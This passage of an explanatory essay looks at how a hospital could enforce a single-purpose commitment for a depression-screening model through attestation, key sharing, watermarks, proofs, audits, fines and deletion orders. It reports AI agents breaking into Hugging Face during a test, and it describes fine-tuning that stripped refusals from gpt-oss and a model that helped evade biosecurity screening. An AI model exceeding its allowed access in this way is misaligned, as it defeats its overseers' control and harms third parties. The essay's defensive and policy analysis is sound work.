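1. The hospital encrypts the weights with a key *K* and sends the clinic the encrypted file, which is useless without *K*.
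2. The clinic's server loads the program into a protected area of memory. The processor encrypts this area, so even the server's administrator can't read it.
3. The processor measures the program by computing its hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the code.
4. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, the public key and a random number that the hospital has just sent. It signs with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement.
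5. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts *K* with the program's public key and sends it to the clinic.
6. Only the program has the matching private key, so only the program can recover *K*, unlock the weights and score the recording.

If someone at the clinic changes the program to save the 64 numbers near the model's output, the hash changes and the hospital's server withholds *K*. The clinic can't probe or fine-tune the model, and its patients' recordings stay in the building. The approved program can also require an appointment number for each recording and stop working after a certain date. A large language model would need graphics processors with the same kind of protection, but a screener as small as Kintsugi's could run on an ordinary server processor.

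The score still leaves the protected memory, because a doctor has to read it. The program also can't detect an appointment that the clinic made up. The protection depends on the chip, too. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret signing keys. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement about which program is running, and the hospital would send *K* to a program that saves the weights. Intel and AMD said that their products don't aim to protect against physical attacks of this kind, and an insurer that owns a clinic has the physical access needed to carry one out.

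Casper and colleagues think that tying models to secure hardware could help only in niche applications, partly because the hardware may be too expensive for developers with few resources. A screener for a few dozen clinics is one such application. The hospital would have to approve every software update, since each one changes the hash. Independent researchers could test the model for bias only if the hospital approved a second program for that purpose.

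### Theft and open alternatives

All these controls except the licence depend on nobody else having the file. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. Limiting how much data can leave a network makes a very large model slow to copy. This wouldn't help the hospital much, because Kintsugi's 736-megabyte file would take only about a minute to copy over an ordinary 100-megabit connection.

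A developer that relies on another company to host its model also relies on that company's security. Riley recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while pursuing a task in a test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts Kintsugi's model. The break-in could not leak Kintsugi's weights, which were already public, but many developers use such sites to store models that only approved users may download.

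An insurer may not need to steal a model's weights if it can download a similar model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models lag 6 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. The gap has since narrowed. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model about three months behind the best publicly available closed one in December 2026. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. For general abilities, then, access control mainly delays misuse. Software companies can use the delay to repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but job applicants have no similar way to prepare for a model that screens them for depression.

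### A new owner or a new policy

The hospital writes the rules that its server enforces, so it can add the insurer to the list of approved users at any time. A buyer of the hospital could do the same. Experience with personal data suggests that whether a promise to restrict use is kept after a sale often depends on who can enforce it.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, which made this matching possible. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information but left the merger in place. It was more careful when Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. It approved that deal in 2020 only after Google agreed to keep European users' health data separate and not use it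 for advertising for ten years, with an independent trustee checking compliance. This limit on how the data could be used was a condition of the sale, and Google could not drop it on its own. A hospital could ask a regulator for a similar condition when a model is sold, though most sales of small models would never reach a competition authority.

Insolvency is harder, because an administrator has to raise money for creditors. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding the data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy statement allowed it to transfer that data to a new owner. Regeneron, a drug company, won the auction with a bid of $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki then offered $305 million, and a court approved that sale in June. The buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policies. Customers were fortunate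 that the highest bidder wanted to continue the same business, because the highest bidder for a depression model may well be an insurer. An administrator can also often refuse to continue a contract, which would leave the clinics with a claim for damages against a company that has no money.

A company that holds the weights can change its restrictions on how the model is used, even if the company isn't sold. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. OpenAI's biology terms let the company change them after reasonable notice, and customers accept the new version by continuing to use the service. The people a restriction protects, such as job applicants, usually aren't parties to the contract and have no say in the change.

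Attestation could bind the holder too, if the hospital gave up control of *K*. One method, secret sharing, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. The hospital chooses a random number *a* and considers the line

*y*(*t*) = *K* + *a* · *t*

It gives *y*(1) to a patients' association, *y*(2) to a regulator and keeps *y*(3) itself. Any two of them can work out the line and find *K* at *t* = 0. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime, one share alone reveals nothing. Each party's server would send its share only to the approved program, so the hospital's new owner would need the association or the regulator to approve a program for insurers. This works only if the hospital has destroyed its own copies of *K* and the unencrypted weights, and the recordings it could use to retrain the model. The arrangement would also need a plan in case two of the three parties cease to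 exist, because the clinics would then lose the model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A powerful customer may reject a developer's limits on use, as the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) did in a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

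Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events that followed, based on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

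Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

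On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

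The contract held the department to the limits only for a while. Anthropic could refuse to remove them, but the department could stop buying. Anthropic survived losing a $200 million contract, but a startup as short of money as Kintsugi would find it much harder to turn down its largest customer. A public hospital might be in an even weaker position if the demand came from the government that owns it.

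The appeals court's reasoning also matters for technical limits. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. A supplier that can enforce a restriction by technical means can also change the product or switch it off, and a customer that depends on the product may see that as a danger. Clinics could have the same worry about a hospital that can withhold *K*. A published list of reasons for refusing access and a notice period before any change would help reassure them.

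### The case for releasing the weights

Some people object to giving any holder this much power. Casper and colleagues describe wider research and the decentralisation of power as key benefits of open weights, and note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced ones. Most of the tests for hidden abilities described earlier also require access to the weights or activations. If the hospital keeps its model closed, outsiders have to trust its account of what the model can do or persuade it to give them access.

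Open weights also have practical advantages for patients. A clinic can analyse voices on its own computer without sending them to anyone, and without the special hardware that attestation requires. It can keep using the model if the developer goes out of business, as Kintsugi did. Clinics in poor countries can adapt the model to their own languages without asking for permission. But a developer can never take back weights it has released. When it is unsure about the harm, that favours starting with a service or a small group of vetted researchers, since it can always release the weights later.

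The hospital's choice also depends on how much better its screener is than the models people can already download. An insurer can use Kintsugi's model today for free. If the hospital's model is no more accurate, keeping it closed does little to protect insurance applicants. It still protects the volunteers, because an outsider without the weights has fewer ways to find out whose recordings the hospital used.

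## Proving the promise and acting when it is broken

An outsider who wants to check a hospital's single-purpose promise needs to know which model is running, what data the hospital trained it on, what else somebody could adapt it to do, and what people do with its scores. Some of this can be proved. For the rest, the outsider has to rely on what the hospital or a later owner would lose by breaking the promise.

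### Which model is running

If the hospital publishes the hash of its weights file, an outside tester can confirm that the file it received is the one the hospital named. This doesn't show which file is on the server, so the hospital could give the tester a locked model and run an unlocked one.

A zero-knowledge proof can settle that. It convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it:

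1. The hospital publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. A clinic sends in a recording *x*. The server returns the score *y* and a proof that *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* uses exactly the committed weights.
3. The clinic's software checks the proof, which takes far less work than producing it.

In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, a system that could produce such a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A screener the size of Kintsugi's has about a seventieth as many weights, so a clinic that can wait a little might get a proof with every score. Attested hardware gives a similar assurance with much less computation, but the clinic has to trust the chip.

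Both methods show where a particular score came from, but neither rules out that the hospital has a second copy of the model on another machine or has sold one.

To recognise a copy elsewhere, the hospital can mark its model. One kind of watermark spreads a faint pattern over all the weights. Suppose the hospital picks a secret list *s* of +1s and −1s, one for each weight, and adds ε·*s* to the weights before anyone gets a copy. To test a suspect file with weights *v*, it calculates

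*T* = (*v*₁*s*₁ + *v*₂*s*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (σ·√*n*)

where *n* is the number of weights and σ their typical size. In an unrelated model the pluses and minuses roughly cancel, and *T* almost always lies between −3 and 3. In a marked copy, *T* is around ε·√*n*/σ. With 184 million weights, a pattern only a thousandth the size of a typical weight gives a *T* of about 14, which chance can't explain.

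The insurer could hide the pattern by reordering the model's neurons, which leaves the scores unchanged, though the hospital could often match them to the neurons in its own model. A copy that the insurer trained on the model's answers is harder to identify because its weights never contained the pattern. Casper and colleagues note that even the sturdier watermarks remain vulnerable to this kind of copying. Even without a planted mark, statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. Comparing two particular models takes little computation, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. Most of these methods also need the suspect model's file, and an insurer that uses the model secretly won't publish it, so a court or regulator would have to obtain it.

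### What the hospital trained it on

The simplest evidence is a record made before training, with a list of the recordings, the consent forms and the training code. If the hospital publishes a hash of this record the day it is made, it can't change the record later without being detected. But it could still have trained the model on something else.

A proof of training connects the record to the weights. The hospital saves the weights at regular intervals and notes which examples it used in between. An auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for those intervals, and checks whether the results come close to the saved weights. They will rarely match exactly because processors round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to allow for small differences. Researchers have shown that a forger can exploit this allowance.

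The auditor also needs the patients' recordings, which the hospital may not be free to share. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem by establishing facts about the training without revealing the data. According to Casper and colleagues, they require too much computing for models with billions of weights, and most research covers only simple facts, such as whether the developer included certain data. Casper and colleagues expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications. A small medical model may be one of these, but if the hospital started from Whisper, the proof would cover the hospital's recordings but not the audio OpenAI used to train Whisper.

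A proof of training also can't rule out latent abilities, such as estimating age, because the hospital never trained the model for those.

### What somebody could turn it into

A developer can answer this question directly by attempting the forbidden fine-tuning before release. OpenAI did so in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight language model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

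They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for answers that meet a chosen goal. Rewarding compliance with dangerous requests cut refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology training improved the model's scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but it beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on only one of the company's own biology tests, by a single point. The cybersecurity training made little difference. On simulated computer networks, every version of the model failed every task unless it was given hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

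Some features of the test may have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training data covered only some of the relevant skills, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same treatment, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. OpenAI chose the threshold and made the decision itself, although SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped with some of the tests.

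The method suits a single-purpose commitment because it examines what the file could be turned into and compares the result with what an attacker could get elsewhere. The hospital could use it to test for age estimation within the €20,000 computing budget in its specification.

Casper and colleagues reviewed ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss had documentation that reported a test of this kind. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

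At least one developer has done so since. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports a fine-tuning study of the worst-case capabilities of Inkling, an open model released in July 2026, alongside tests by four outside organisations. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that versions with refusals suppressed were also tested. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond what open models already posed.

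The practice is not yet standard, though. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions extra safety training and says that the model met the company's release thresholds. It doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning, and refers readers to a model card and a forthcoming report for details. In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should treat such tests as a necessary step before an open release. The framework describes how Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, but not whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it dangerous.

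For narrow scientific models, outsiders have done some of this work. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the genetic model Evo 2 after its release. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* found that filtering the training data of protein models weakened the targeted ability, but the effect didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning. Some developers have cited such filtering as a reason to release their weights.

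Outside testing is more useful before release, when the developer can still act on it. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to its closed model GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the external filters rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

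A tester of the hospital's screener would need the weights as well, since testing only inputs and outputs doesn't cover modified models, as the AI Security Institute points out. The tester should put the hash of the weights file in its report. A clinic can then use a zero-knowledge proof or attestation to check that its scores come from the tested model, as long as the hospital ties its commitment to the same file.

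### What people use it for

For a model on the hospital's server, the main evidence of use is the log. The hospital can make later changes to the log detectable by chaining its entries together:

*h*ₜ = hash(entry *t*, *h*ₜ₋₁)

Each value depends on every earlier entry. If the hospital sends the latest value to a patients' association every evening, it can't delete a recording from last month without changing values that the association already has.

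The auditor can then compare random entries with the clinics' appointment books. If 1% of the entries in a very large log are recordings with no appointment, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To catch a clinic that invents appointments, the auditor has to contact some of the patients.

A regulator looking for a stolen copy, or for a score that a clinic has passed on, has to examine the insurer instead of the log. It could inspect the formula that sets premiums, or have volunteers with known depression scores call the hotline and compare the premiums the insurer offers them. It would need many callers, because premiums also depend on other things. The regulator may be most likely to discover the practice if an employee reports it.

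### When breaking the promise pays

A promise that nobody can fully verify may still be credible if the people bound by it expect to lose by breaking it. Breaking it pays if

*B* > *C* + *p*·*F*

where *B* is the gain, *C* the cost of repurposing the model, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. This assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, and that it keeps the gain even if it is caught.

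The following figures are invented. An insurer has taken over the hospital's model and its promise, and could earn €1 million by forecasting callers' claims. It could build or buy a substitute for the model for €400,000. However good the hospital's lock is, the insurer never has to spend more than that, so the lock can't raise *C* above €400,000. If the chance of detection is 0.1, even a perfect lock fails unless

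*F* ≥ (€1,000,000 − €400,000) / 0.1 = €6 million

The lock still helps. If repurposing an unlocked model costs €20,000, the penalty would have to be at least €9.8 million without a lock.

The calculation works only if the penalty applies to the forbidden forecast, whichever model produces it. If the promise covers just the hospital's model, the insurer can switch to the substitute and still make €600,000 without breaking its promise, which would leave the applicants no better off.

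For same-function reuse, *C* is close to zero because the model already produces the depression score, so the penalty has to be at least €10 million. The calculation is nearly the same for new functions if a hospital has kept an unlocked copy, since the lock adds nothing to that hospital's costs.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a new function, with a perfect lock | Penalty needed for the same function |
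|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | €12 million | €20 million |
| 0.1 | €6 million | €10 million |
| 0.5 | €1.2 million | €2 million |

Better detection can therefore achieve more than a better lock. With no lock, raising the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the necessary penalty from €9.8 million to just under €2 million.

The real chance of detection is hard to know. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports a detection rate for one setting, in which customers fine-tune a model through a company's service. An AI agent examined eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. It detected 56.2% of the harmful cases when the researchers set it to raise a false alarm in 1% of the harmless cases.

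The result is promising, but a company couldn't impose a penalty based on an alarm alone. If 10 of every 10,000 customers had harmful aims, the agent would flag about 6 of them and about 100 innocent ones. The agent also had the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. An insurer that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computers gives an auditor none of these, so detection is probably much less likely.

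The penalty also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a start-up with €2 million in assets, rather than the insurer, held the model and could make the same gain. A €10 million penalty would cost it no more than €2 million, so the chance of detection would have to be at least 0.3 for a perfectly locked new function and 0.5 for the depression score. A company that is about to go bankrupt has even less to lose.

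### Fines

On paper, the GDPR lets regulators fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching basic principles such as purpose limitation. For an insurer with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €400 million.

Actual fines on hospitals have been far smaller. Portugal's regulator fined a hospital €400,000 in 2018 because too many of its staff could open patients' files. The Dutch regulator fined a hospital in The Hague €460,000 in 2019 after dozens of employees had looked at a well-known patient's file, and a court later reduced this to €350,000. These breaches were different from selling a model, but the fines give some idea of the scale. With a penalty of €400,000, the insurer in the example would pay €800,000 in total for a substitute and the fine, and would make a profit even if it were certain to be caught.

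Regulators may also have no breach to fine, because the GDPR doesn't stop a hospital from selling an anonymous model, even one it promised never to sell. The insurer could still be fined for processing callers' health data without valid consent. A public hospital may escape fines altogether, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether to fine public bodies, and Germany mostly exempts them.

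Collecting a fine can be difficult too. The American company Clearview AI built a face recognition service from photographs it gathered online. It has no office in the EU, which makes fines against it hard to enforce. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete people's data. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had sent no proof that it had complied. The Dutch regulator fined it a further €30.5 million in 2024. It said the earlier fines hadn't changed the company's conduct, and it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be held personally liable.

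The hospital can create its own penalty by contract. It could promise to pay a patients' association a fixed sum if it breaks its commitment, and deposit the money with a third party so that the association gets paid even if the hospital becomes insolvent. Courts in many countries can reduce a contractual penalty they consider excessive, and few hospitals could set aside €10 million. A smaller deposit might be enough if the hospital also agrees to inspections that are likely to detect a breach.

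### Orders to delete a model

The EDPB accepts that regulators may also order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has more experience with such orders.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | The photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, and face recognition models developed with users' photos | None |
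| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its diet app collected children's data without their parents' permission | The data, and any algorithms derived from them | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images, and any algorithms developed from them | None |
| Avast, 2024 | The company sold its users' browsing data after promising to protect them from tracking | The data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and any products or algorithms derived from them | $16.5 million |

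The FTC also banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. That ban came closest to controlling a purpose because it covered any such system, not just the models the company had to delete.

All four orders came from settlements and concerned how companies had collected or used people's data. None involved a lawfully trained model that its owner later used for another purpose. But American law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, so the FTC would have grounds to act against a company that published a single-purpose commitment and then broke it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, which makes deletion more important as a penalty. It also has little authority over non-profits, which run many American hospitals.

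An order to delete a model costs its owner only what the model is still worth. By the time of its order, Everalbum had turned to selling face recognition to businesses under the name Paravision, and the company said its latest model used none of the app users' data. An insurer that has used the depression screener for three years and built a successor can delete the original and keep the profits and the successor. An effective order therefore has to cover models derived from the original, including any that the insurer trained on the original's scores. It should also cover the stored scores, because the insurer could use them to train another copy.

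Verifying that a model has been deleted is harder than verifying most other facts about it. A company can show an inspector an empty folder or swear that it has deleted every copy, but a copy may remain in a backup, on a former employee's laptop or with a customer. No test can prove that every copy is gone, although a watermark can prove that a particular file is a copy. The FTC told Rite Aid to instruct third parties to delete what they had, but this works only if the company knows who they are and they comply. Once a developer has published the weights, as Kintsugi did, an order against the developer doesn't bind the people who downloaded them.

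The hospital can make deletion easier to check by encrypting every copy outside the protected hardware from the start. Destroying the key then makes all of those copies useless, including forgotten backups. Each party holding a share of the key can confirm that it has destroyed its share. But the hospital had the weights before it encrypted them, and it can't prove that nobody saved a copy then.
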